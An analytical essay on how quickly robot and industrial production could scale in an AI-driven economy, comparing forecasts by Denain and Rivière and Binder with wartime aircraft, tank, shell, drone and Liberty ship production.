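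Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose robots deliver lunches along pavements. He saw them working at George Mason University six years earlier and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mix of repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins. Driverless taxis now work, but he expects them to take years more to replace most ordinary taxis, because companies have to build factories and win approval from regulators. He expects a gap of 10 to 20 years between a prototype humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

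Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thought these robots were not very useful mainly because of poor software, the same problem that had held back driverless cars. If better AI fixed that, many robots would already be available to use it, and production would already be growing. She asked whether forecasters should extrapolate this trend, as they do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but not that reliability improves as predictably. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is uneconomic however good its software is. He recalled that ten years ago Waymo's cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but nobody could tell how long it would take to remove the remaining errors.

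Starship is weak evidence about a mobilization because it came from a business with thin margins and no demand shock behind it. Driverless cars attracted far more investment, but much of their delay came from software, which better AI would improve first. Lee's point about wear is harder to answer, because engineers can speed up durability tests but still have to run machines until they break.

Lee's forecast also implies faster growth than it seems to. If 10,000 robots are in use when the good prototype appears, reaching 100 million in ten years requires 2.5x growth every year. American aircraft output grew 2.5x in 1942 and did not grow that fast again. Even reaching a billion robots in twenty years would require about 1.8x growth every year. Lee is more sceptical about when the prototype will arrive and whether robots will entirely replace people than about rapid growth in manufacturing.

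Lee also concedes to Cotra that AI-directed human labour could sustain a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra suggests that such a system might need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks that is far too few, because mines, forests and telephone lines are scattered across the world and each would need someone on the spot for the last 1 per cent of the work. He also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge of chip workers. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge because it would be profitable, and thinks more capable systems could work out much of the rest by trial and error. She also gives some weight to the possibility that superintelligent systems could bypass robots by directing laboratory work and developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

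### The pace of organizations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The new essay, which announces a research organization to study such bottlenecks, uses medicine as its example. AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues start from that limit and then ask how testing could become faster.

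The war is evidence against the view that organizations always change slowly. Higgs describes an economy that was still mainly market-driven in 1940, almost completely controlled by officials by the start of 1943, and free of most controls by 1947. During those years, millions of people changed jobs, employers and often cities. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that Americans accepted this because they were at war, and that profit alone might not persuade them to accept it again. AI systems could avoid some of the resistance by running new companies from the start, but those companies would still depend on suppliers, electricity networks and permit offices whose staff would have no wartime reason to hurry.

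## The case that a limited speed-up carries over

Profit gives suppliers some reason to hurry even in peacetime. A forecaster who doesn't expect a repeat of the 1940s mobilization can still expect a surge in demand to speed up robot production, and can estimate by how much from past surges. Denain and Rivière did this in their April 2026 report for Epoch AI. They imagined that robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, so buyers would take every robot that factories could make. They assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion, and they mostly set aside the possibility that robots would build more robots. Under those assumptions, they expect output to grow very fast but stay far below a billion robots a year in 2030.

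### Growth before and after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière compared annual production multipliers before and after six wartime demand shocks. The last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
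| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

(FPV means first-person view. The operator flies a small drone through a headset that shows the picture from its camera.)

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies annual growth by 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". For example, they apply this range to four-legged robots, which companies buy mainly for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 in 2025, and output has been doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3x a year. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2x to 5.1x a year, which means doubling every five to seven months (they say five to eight). On current trends, factories would be making about 500,000 a year by the end of 2027. If the shock came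 then and the faster growth lasted three years, output would reach roughly 16 to 65 million a year by the end of 2030, which Denain and Rivière round to 15 to 60 million.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output has been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière are more cautious here and assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months before the shock arrives, because output started from a few hundred and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The same calculation then gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

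### Weaknesses of the multipliers

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the highest and lowest ratios in the table. With all six cases included, the doubling time for four-legged robots could be anywhere from three and a half to eight months. Leaving out synthetic rubber makes sense for four-legged robots, because factories already make them by the tens of thousands, while synthetic rubber was a new process that started from almost nothing. Leaving it out is harder to justify for humanoids, whose industry is much smaller.

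The drone figures look wrong. Denain and Rivière themselves write that FPV production grew from artisan workshops to more than two million a year, which cannot happen at 1.32x a year. Their estimate for drones of all kinds is a doubling every 33 months, or 1.29x a year, so the row probably describes the whole drone market, of which Ukraine's purchases are only a part.

Four of the six cases come from one war, and Denain and Rivière looked for shocks that had "forced rapid production ramp-ups". They would have left out a shock that failed to raise output, so the range probably overstates how much demand can raise it. A single multiplier also does not show the slowdown within each case. American military aircraft deliveries rose 14-fold between 1940 and 1943, but three years of growth at the 1941 rate would have multiplied them by more than 30.

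The ratio may also be the wrong thing to carry over. American tank output was already growing 2.57x a year before the shock, perhaps because rearmament had begun, and a higher starting rate makes the acceleration look smaller. A forecaster could instead apply the wartime growth rates directly. Starting from 500,000 four-legged robots, three years at the Soviet tank rate would give about 3.5 million a year, and three years at the American rate about 45 million. Compared with using the ratio, this lowers the top of the range by less than a third and the bottom by more than three-quarters.

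### From 10,000 robots to a billion

The multipliers can also test the claim that wartime effort alone could raise output tenfold every year. Going from the 10,000 humanoids a year in *How quickly could robots scale up* to a billion means multiplying output by 100,000. The time this takes is

years = log(100,000) ÷ log(annual production multiplier).

| Annual production multiplier | Years to a billion robots a year |
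|---|---|
| 10x (the tenfold claim) | 5.0 |
| 4.47x (US tanks) | 7.7 |
| 2.8x (US fighters) | 11.2 |
| 1.7x (US and EU shells since 2022) | 21.7 |

Even the 7.7 years is generous, because the American mobilization lasted only about five.

If AI direction made everything five times faster, the choice of wartime rate would matter much less. Reaching a billion robots a year would take a year and a half at the tank rate and a little over two years at the fighter rate, instead of one year. Denain and Rivière's study corrects the wartime baseline but does not test the fivefold gain.

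### Factories and reducers

Denain and Rivière looked at what it takes to build a factory and supply it with components, to find out what would limit robot production. They think a Chinese company with unlimited money and demand could build a robot factory in six to nine months, compared with the usual ten to twelve in China. A new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, but refitting a car plant could cut that to six to ten months.

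Their best example is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which went from groundbreaking to trial car production in eight months. The eight months exclude the planning before groundbreaking and the time from trial cars to usable output.

A long build time delays the start of growth more than it lowers the growth rate, because companies can build many factories at once. If the shock came at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building, which would leave about two years of fast production before the end of 2030.

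Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. They base the floor space on RoboFab, a factory owned by the humanoid maker Agility, and assume it will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 a year, so the estimate depends on Agility's plan to expand production, although the resulting output per square foot is close to that of car factories. At the same density, a billion robots a year would need about 2,000 such plants, including any that carmakers converted.

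Most components would not limit production. Factories already make seven billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, for example. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 reducers.

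Humanoid robots use planetary reducers to carry the load in joints such as the thighs. Manufacturers make about three million of these a year and a humanoid uses about six, so a year's world supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Manufacturers also make two million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid uses four, which gives the same limit. Both calculations assume that nobody else buys any reducers, so the practical limit is lower. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, though warehouse and simple factory jobs may not require such hands.

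Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock, and think a shock could multiply it by 10 to 30. They point out that reducers need accuracy to micrometres, not nanometres, and no clean rooms, and that Chinese firms are already investing heavily in them. These are good reasons to expect growth, but they don't establish how fast it would be. To grow 10 to 30 times in three years, reducer output would have to multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, which is about as fast as the wartime aircraft industry grew.

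Denain and Rivière consider factories and components together to estimate the annual rate production could reach by the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

| Robot | Achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
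| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The middle estimate for four-legged robots is their central one. For humanoids, these figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million they got from historical growth rates, mainly because of the wait for factories and reducers, but they are still very high. Going from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million would take growth of 2.9x to 3.7x a year, which is faster than American wartime production of fighters grew but slower than that of tanks. A forecaster who takes this view therefore expects production of a favoured product to grow at roughly wartime rates, but doesn't expect AI to multiply those rates.

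### Artillery shells since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, countries that had not put their own economies on a war footing urgently needed 155mm shells, the standard NATO calibre. The US Army aimed to raise output from about 14,000 shells a month to 100,000 by October 2025. *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (Breaking Defense, 2026) cites an inspector general's report as finding that output had reached 36,000 a month by March 2026. Output had grown roughly 1.3x a year, or 2.6-fold in about four years, which is less than American aircraft deliveries grew in 1941 alone.

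One plant makes the metal body of the shell and another fills it with explosive. The inspector general called the metal bodies "the limiting factor" in reaching 100,000 shells a month, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). Only one of the four plants meant to make them was on target.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
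| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The plants together made about 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so filling may also have limited output. Army officials expect to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027.

The Mesquite plant was entirely new. The Army ordered it in November 2022 and opened it in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made one acceptable part. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes the inspector general's explanation. The contractor, General Dynamics, proposed buying machinery for an older shell and adapting it to a newer one that is slightly longer and heavier. Officials knew the process was unproven but accepted it because the machinery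 was available and they expected adapting it to be faster than obtaining new equipment.

Mesquite took eighteen months to build, measured to the opening ceremony, but after more than forty months it still had no usable output. More skilled engineers, human or AI, might have seen that the machinery would not do the job. They would then have had to wait for new machines, which was the delay the Army was trying to avoid.

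Another American plant shows how much time can pass before construction even starts. In August 2025 the Army awarded a $635 million contract to design and build a shell plant in Iowa (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). To save time, it skipped competitive bidding and let work begin before the two sides had agreed final terms. But it didn't break ground until 15 July 2026, eleven months after awarding the contract (Chambers 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). Tesla took less time than that to go from groundbreaking to trial cars in Shanghai.

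Europe seems to have done better. EU factories could make only 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year in 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months. They reached that total eight months late, and it included missiles and ammunition from existing stocks, so it is a poor measure of production. In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said Europe was making more than two million shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). If he is right, output had grown at least fivefold in about four years, or 1.5x to 1.6x a year.

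The official figures may be too high. Brussels Signal's *EU ammunition production vastly overstated investigative journalists claim* (2024) reported that journalists at The Investigative Desk had examined earlier EU claims and concluded that the Commission was overestimating capacity. In November 2025, the European Commission's *ASAP EU strengthens ammunition production capacity Norway* (2025) still described a capacity of two million as an objective. Denain and Rivière's 1.7x a year for America and Europe together is therefore a little high even if Kubilius is right, and much too high for America alone.

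European governments held back their own expansion of arms production by being slow to commit to purchases. In December 2024, Kubilius told a Ukrainian broadcaster that arms makers lacked the long-term contracts they needed to increase production (Diakonov, 2024, *EU to increase artillery shell production to 2 million in 2025*). A company that builds a shell line has to worry that orders will stop when the war ends. The EU has also had to subsidise gunpowder, explosives and testing, because extra shell bodies are useless without them.

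Some of the new capacity is only now arriving. Diehl opened a German line for shell bodies in November 2026, as hartpunkt reported in *Diehl Metall und Diehl Defence weihen neue Produktionslinie für Hüllen von 155-mm-Artilleriegeschossen* (2026). Rheinmetall's new plant at Unterlüß made tens of thousands of shells in just under a year and should reach a capacity of 350,000 a year in 2027, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів* (2026).

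Shell production may understate how much demand could speed up robot production, because companies with years of profitable robot orders would not wait for a government to sign a contract. The Mesquite plant is harder to discount on these grounds, since the Army had spent $469 million on it and wanted every part it could make.

### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's production of FPV drones has grown much faster than shell production. It rose from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to about three million in 2025, according to Just Security's *Ukraine drone superpower*. That growth of 8x to 10x a year for three years is the best evidence that output of a manufactured product can grow tenfold a year. Humanoid production today is almost as small as drone production was in 2022, so the small starting number does not weaken the comparison.

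The annual growth multiplier has since fallen as the industry has grown, as it did with American aircraft. *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that the Ukrainian military expected to receive three million drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times the previous year's number. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gives an expected total of six to seven million for 2026, a little over twice the 2025 figure.

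Other figures for 2026 are higher but measure different things. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine produces ten million drones a year and aims for twenty million, but those figures cover drones of every kind. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the defence ministry said in October that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The agency is the military's main supplier but not its only one, so some of that increase may come from orders that other buyers used to place.

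Lack of money kept Ukraine's drone production from growing faster. In June 2025 Zelensky told a NATO industry forum that Ukraine could make about eight million drones and other unmanned systems a year but could not afford to, according to the defence publisher Janes. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports that by early 2026 more than 160 companies had a combined capacity of over eight million FPV drones a year, more than twice what the country had made in 2025. A buyer with unlimited funds might have got considerably more drones, so for this product the war was not a complete demand shock.

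Ukrainian companies make a simple product, FPV drones at $300 to $400 each, and they did not have to build the whole supply chain. They make only 25 per cent of the flight controllers and 14 per cent of the electric motors in the country's FPV drones, and China remains a critical supplier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. A humanoid maker could not rely on imports in the same way, because ten million humanoids would need about 60 million planetary reducers and the world makes three million a year.

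## Idle capacity and the conversion of existing factories

Ukrainian companies could expand drone production quickly partly because factories in China already made the motors. American manufacturers had spare capacity at home when they began expanding in 1940. The Depression had left millions of people out of work, and one Pittsburgh steel mill had restarted in late 1939 after ten years idle. If most of the wartime speed came from putting idle people and machines back to work, it is a poor guide to how fast an economy with little idle capacity could expand.

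### When the slack ran out

Steel mills were almost full by 1941, while unemployment kept falling until 1944.

| Year | Official unemployment rate | Steel capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 19.0% | 39.6% |
| 1939 | 17.2% | |
| 1940 | 14.6% | 82.1% |
| 1941 | 9.9% | 97.3% |
| 1942 | 4.7% | 96.8% |
| 1943 | 1.9% | 98.1% |

The steel figures come from Gordon and Krenn's *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41* (2014). Steel was the only important industry for which they could compare output with capacity in 1940 and 1941. They estimated the whole economy's potential output, or what it could produce in normal peacetime conditions, by drawing a steady growth trend through five years between 1913 and 1954. Actual output was about 22 per cent below this trend in early 1939 and reached it a few weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If potential output grew more slowly than usual in the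 1930s, which is plausible because firms invested so little, actual output reached potential even earlier.

Gordon and Krenn also estimate that until mid-1941 an extra dollar of government spending raised total output by about $2.50. The figure drops sharply once they include the second half of the year, when military orders began to displace civilian ones.

Some industries had little slack even at the start. Machine-tool makers were working close to capacity in April 1940, and by January 1941 they were running day and night, seven days a week. A Vermont company that made 5 per cent of the country's machine tools lengthened its delivery times from six months to a year. New factories needed these tools, so the supply of machine tools limited the expansion before steel capacity did.

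Factories ran out of spare capacity before they ran out of spare workers. Unemployment was still 8.1 per cent at the end of 1941 and fell to 1.6 per cent two years later, according to FRED's quarterly series *Unemployment Rate for United States*. The official count treated people in government relief jobs as unemployed. Darby argues in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* that this overstated unemployment by 4 to 7 percentage points between 1934 and 1941. But relief workers readily left for better-paid jobs in industry, so the official count is probably the better guide to how many people factories could hire.

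Closing a gap of 22 per cent would raise output by about a quarter, which is roughly half the growth that Gropman reports for 1939 to 1944. Slack accounts for much less of the growth in aircraft production, because about 85 per cent of the rise in annual deliveries between 1940 and 1944 came after 1941, when the economy had little or no spare plant.

A shortage of idle capacity today therefore doesn't rule out very fast growth in one favoured product, but other buyers would have to give something up almost immediately. In 1940 they didn't have to, and private spending rose from 70.8 per cent of potential output in spring 1940 to 76.4 per cent in summer 1941, while government spending also rose rapidly.

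### Aircraft plants that ran short of capacity

A plant with no spare capacity can still raise output if it becomes more productive. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) studied whether high demand made wartime aircraft plants more productive. Its data come from monthly reports that the Army Air Forces required from every manufacturer, covering 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. For each model at each plant, the reports give the hours of work that went into the last aircraft finished that month. They also record floor space and shifts.

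Comparing busy plants with quiet ones would be misleading, because the government gave more orders to plants that were already efficient. Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers, orders rose across bomber plants, regardless of how efficient each one was. For each model at each plant, Ilzetzki predicted demand from the output of all other production lines making the same class of aircraft, then measured how productivity changed when predicted demand rose.

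An extra 10 per cent of demand raised output per hour worked by about 3 per cent within a year, relative to other plants. Output relative to labour and floor space combined rose by a similar amount, even after allowing for longer shifts. In plants that had run their equipment for more hours than the median plant early in the war, the gain in output per hour worked was 60 per cent larger than in the others, and the gain in output relative to labour and floor space was twice as large.

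Managers had several ways to get more output from a full plant. The industry moved from building aircraft almost by hand to assembling standard parts on production lines, and there is some evidence that plants with high demand made this change mainly when they were short of capacity. In the six months after a rise in demand, the busiest plants also moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside suppliers. Part of the gain therefore depended on those suppliers having spare capacity.

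Ilzetzki's result is compatible with Field's finding that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, because Ilzetzki follows each model on its own production line and so leaves out the time a factory loses when it switches models.

The study compares plants with one another, so it can't show how much high demand raised the productivity of the whole industry. Even the less busy plants were working harder than in peacetime, so it has no comparison group with idle capacity. The busiest plants also tended to be older, though the result became slightly stronger when Ilzetzki allowed for age. The industry was also young, and its average plant dated from 1934. Humanoid makers may be in a similar position now, with large gains still to come from mass production, whereas carmakers adopted mass production long ago.

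The study partly supports Shulman's argument. Managers evidently could have used better methods earlier but adopted them only under pressure, and an AI manager might adopt them sooner. But measured productivity rose by about a third of a per cent for each per cent of extra demand, so most of the extra aircraft still required more workers and more floor space.

### How the car industry converted

Unlike idle steel mills, car plants were busy. In May 1941 carmakers could not make new cars as fast as people bought them. That month the government announced a cut of one-fifth in civilian car production. In the autumn it ordered production cut by half, and in February 1942 it stopped civilian car production altogether.

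Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit* (1941) reported that the first cut in car production would release an estimated 70,000 skilled workers and 1.38 million tons of steel, nearly 2 per cent of the country's steel capacity. General Motors' decision not to bring out a new model released another $35 million worth of machine tooling and 15 million hours of work.

Engineers reused much of the machinery. The carmaker Hudson cleared part of a factory and filled it with machines for making aircraft parts, according to a photograph caption in the Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production*. Many of the machines had previously made car parts. In *Conversion for War*, Geschelin (1942) describes how car plants switched to war equipment with virtually no new machine tools, though the new work was much harder. A connecting rod took 25 operations for a Cadillac engine and 93 for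 an Allison aircraft engine. A shop that kept the same machines and hours would therefore make far fewer aircraft engines than car engines.

According to EBSCO's overview of the car industry's conversion, manufacturers were producing trucks, tanks, aircraft components and small arms by the middle of 1942, only a few months after the last civilian cars. Conversion took longer than these dates suggest, because some manufacturers, such as Hudson, had started on arms contracts long before car production ended.

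Many of the best-known weapons came from new plants. Chrysler built its tank arsenal from scratch, and Ford did the same at Willow Run. Construction of the shipyards at Richmond, California, which built 747 Liberty ships, began on mudflats in December 1940. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* lists the wartime plants of car companies and marks the Buick and Dodge plants in Chicago as new construction. Continental Motors, a nearly defunct carmaker, comes closest to the popular picture of an idle car factory converted to war production. In September 1940 it signed a contract to adapt an aircraft engine for tanks, and the government paid to refit its empty factory.

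Field's capital figures allow a crude estimate of how much war output came from new plants. In 1944, government-owned plants, most of them new, made up about a third of manufacturing capital, and munitions were about 40 per cent of manufacturing output. If every dollar of capital produced the same amount and all the government's plants made munitions, they would have produced about five-sixths of all munitions. The true share was probably lower, because some of these plants made materials such as synthetic rubber. Private plants made the rest, and only some of them had converted from civilian work.

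Aircraft assembly relied heavily on added floor space. In Ilzetzki's figures, the space in use grew to about 2.5 times its January 1942 level, so roughly 60 per cent of the later total was new or newly in use. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, attributes the success of the aircraft programme largely to the expansion of capacity in 1940 and 1941, before the carmakers stopped making cars.

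Conversion was therefore a useful supplement to new construction, particularly for vehicles, engines and parts. Carmakers did switch products, but much of the final output came from factories that needed no conversion, which weakens the wartime precedent for making a billion robots a year in car plants.

### Refitting a car plant now

Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. As an example, they cite Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and give eight to ten months for its change from petrol to electric vehicles. That seems broadly in line with the war, when carmakers needed a few months to convert after building their last cars but had often prepared in advance.

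The Louisville plant would still make vehicles after its refit. A robot maker could keep the building, the power supply and many of the workers, but would need different production lines and a supply of small motors and gears. So six to ten months is probably optimistic for the first such plant. Engineers could refit later plants faster by copying it.

To convert car plants, a robot maker would also need some carmakers to stop making cars. In 1942 the US government stopped them by banning civilian car production. A company with very profitable robots could instead buy the plants, but as cars became scarcer their price would rise, and each further plant would cost more.

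The rest of the economy has much less slack than it did in 1940. US unemployment has been roughly 4 per cent in recent years. Reducing it to the 1.6 per cent of late 1943 would put about 2.4 per cent of the labour force to work, compared with almost 15 per cent between the spring of 1940 and the end of 1943.

Spare industrial capacity is harder to measure. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), a series of posts behind the growth forecast described earlier, uses Federal Reserve figures that put mines at 85 per cent of capacity and utilities at 73 per cent. Running every power station at full capacity would therefore raise electricity output by at most 37 per cent, but power companies need some of that margin for breakdowns and peak demand.

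### Longer hours and displaced office workers

An economy without idle factories could run its existing ones for longer hours. In Ilzetzki's data, the median aircraft plant at the end of 1942 operated at 52 per cent of the level it would have reached by keeping its busiest shift going day and night all week, compared with about 35 per cent in normal times. If output rose in proportion, longer hours produced about 1.5 times as much from the same plant.

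That is a large gain from a change that requires no construction, but it is small compared with the sixteenfold rise in aircraft deliveries, and managers could make the change only once. Even under wartime pressure, the median plant used barely half of its possible hours. Robots could keep plants running longer because they don't need sleep or weekends, although machines would still have to stop for maintenance and cutting tool changes.

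Longer hours matter more in an economy that is expanding itself, because running machines at night produces parts for more machines, which speeds up every later round of growth. Binder estimates the effect from a Census Bureau survey of how much factories could produce in an emergency, with no limits on working hours but realistic time for repairs. A fully automated economy that already had the ideal mix of industries would double in about 0.9 years at emergency hours, compared with 1.2 years at today's hours. Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however long they run. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, growth at emergency hours would be only about 2.5 percentage points a year lower.

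Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could work in factories and on building sites before robots are ready. Davidson and Hadshar allow for a doubling of the manual workforce in this way. To match the official unemployment rate of 1940, AI would have to displace far fewer people, a little over one worker in ten. Binder also expects that workers might crowd into factories during the early boom, because rising prices for physical goods would make factory work pay better.

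These workers would still need machines, so an economy that gained millions of such workers would be more like the United States in late 1941, when workers were available but factories were at full capacity, than in 1939. Gordon and Krenn's evidence from 1941 suggests that factory capacity limits output in this situation, even with unemployment above 8 per cent.

Extra workers would be most useful where the work depends least on plant, as in construction, or where plant stands unused for part of the day. In 1940 and 1941 the hurried building of army camps created 400,000 jobs, more than 1 per cent of total employment. Night shifts give new workers access to existing machines, so extra workers and night shifts, the two substitutes for Depression slack, work much better together than apart. Together they could probably match or exceed the contribution of idle plant in 1940, but only in industries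 that don't already run day and night.

### Binder's model of the transition

Binder modelled how today's economy could turn into one that expands itself. The model includes no idle workers or factories. It estimates how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots could already do every job, starting with existing factories and using current production methods. The calculation repeats four steps.

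1. Each of 71 industries has a stock of buildings and machines, which sets a limit on its output.
2. Part of that output goes to other industries as inputs, part replaces worn-out equipment, and part goes to households. Binder holds household consumption at today's level, so nobody has to accept wartime rationing.
3. What remains can go into new capital. Every industry needs its own fixed mixture of construction, machinery, electronics and other goods, so a shortage of machinery can hold back all of them.
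4. The new capital raises the industries' output limits for the next round.

The limit on investment in step 3 is

new capital ≤ output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital − consumption.

This has to hold for each kind of good separately, because a surplus of services such as haircuts cannot make up for a shortage of steel.

An imaginary planner decides at each moment which industries to expand, to reach the fastest-growing mix as soon as possible. Today's mix is far from that one. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output and would make up about 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. About 13 per cent of national output now goes into physical capital, including houses and offices, and the planner starts by redirecting those resources to machine plants and power stations.

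Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Among the industries that matter most for growth, electricity and other utilities take the longest to double because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's physical size because every other industry uses it.

| Electricity output, compared with today | Normal use of plant | Round-the-clock use |
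|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4x | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8x | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling is by far the slowest, because the planner spends it building the industries that make machines. Growth then approaches the yearly doubling in Binder's main forecast. Binder also modelled consumption that grows with the economy. Even if households took 80 per cent of output, electricity would double in under six years with capacity in use around the clock.

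These doubling times leave out construction lag, because the basic model assumes that new capital, such as a power station, starts working as soon as the planner pays for it. Binder then adds a delay of half a year for buildings and about a tenth of a year for equipment, which averages 0.3 to 0.5 years across all capital. With that delay, the first doubling at round-the-clock use takes about 4 years instead of 2.4, so a modest lag cancels most of the benefit of running around the clock. With an average lag of one year, it takes 5.6 years.

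An average delay of half a year for buildings is short, but less extreme than it sounds. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average brick or beam in a factory that takes a year to build sits unused for about six months. Most factories now take one to two years to build. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces the two average delays with a separate one for each industry. This hardly changes long-run growth, which is 0.68 a year rather than 0.63, or a doubling time of about 1.0 years rather than 1.1.

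Binder also tested something close to wartime conversion, by letting the planner scrap existing buildings and machines and reuse their components. This saves a few months at most, even if the planner can recover everything. Most existing capital is in use producing things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making machine tools. Letting households put off buying durable goods such as cars makes a negligible difference.

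Converting car plants could still be useful despite that result. Robots are a small part of the model's economy, so car plants could supply many of the first ones without doing much to double the country's electricity.

Binder's largest assumption is that full automation exists from the start. The planner never has to wait for engineers to make robots reliable, investors to believe in them, or builders to learn automated methods, all of which Binder accepts would add time. But companies might have already shifted much of their investment towards robots and machinery before AI could do every job, which would shorten the transition.

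The planner is also more capable than any wartime agency, since it knows every industry's needs and never orders the wrong machine. A forum post sharing a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), comments that the analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right for the transition model. If even a perfect planner needs about four years to double electricity output, real companies with the same technology would probably need longer.

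## Settled wartime designs and unsettled AI-era products

Binder's planner never has to wait for a robot design. Wartime manufacturers may have had a similar advantage. If they mostly made products with proven designs, their speed is a poor guide to how fast a company could mass-produce a new kind of robot, chip or reactor.

### The Liberty ship

The Liberty ship is the clearest case of a proven product. In September 1940 Britain was losing cargo ships faster than its yards could replace them, so it sent a mission to North America to order 60 more. The mission brought plans based on the *Dorington Court*, a 1939 cargo ship. In January 1941 President Roosevelt announced 200 more ships, and the US Maritime Commission had to choose between adapting the British plans and producing its own.

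Bourneuf (1990), in *Workhorse of the Fleet*, describes how the Commission chose a hull. Within days its designers had drawn one with straighter lines, which needed less bending of steel plates. The shipbuilders who met to discuss it leaned towards this design, because faster building later might more than make up for a slower start. But nobody had ever built a ship with that hull, and Admiral Vickery, the Commission's vice chairman, thought it too risky. He chose the British design, which a firm of naval architects was already redrawing for American yards.

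The Commission also settled for an old type of engine. Modern ships used steam turbines, but these needed finely made gears, which were scarce, according to the U.S. Maritime Administration's *The Emergency Shipbuilding Program*. Liberty ships therefore had piston engines, which many older seamen already knew how to run.

The designers then simplified the ship further by leaving out equipment such as the gyrocompass and the emergency generator, and the body that approved the design got them to cut the number of plate thicknesses from 75 to 27. Engine parts were interchangeable, so a piston from a West Coast factory fitted an engine from an East Coast one. The Commission signed the first contract on 14 March 1941 and received the first ship on 30 December, nine and a half months later, even though it relied on new shipyards.

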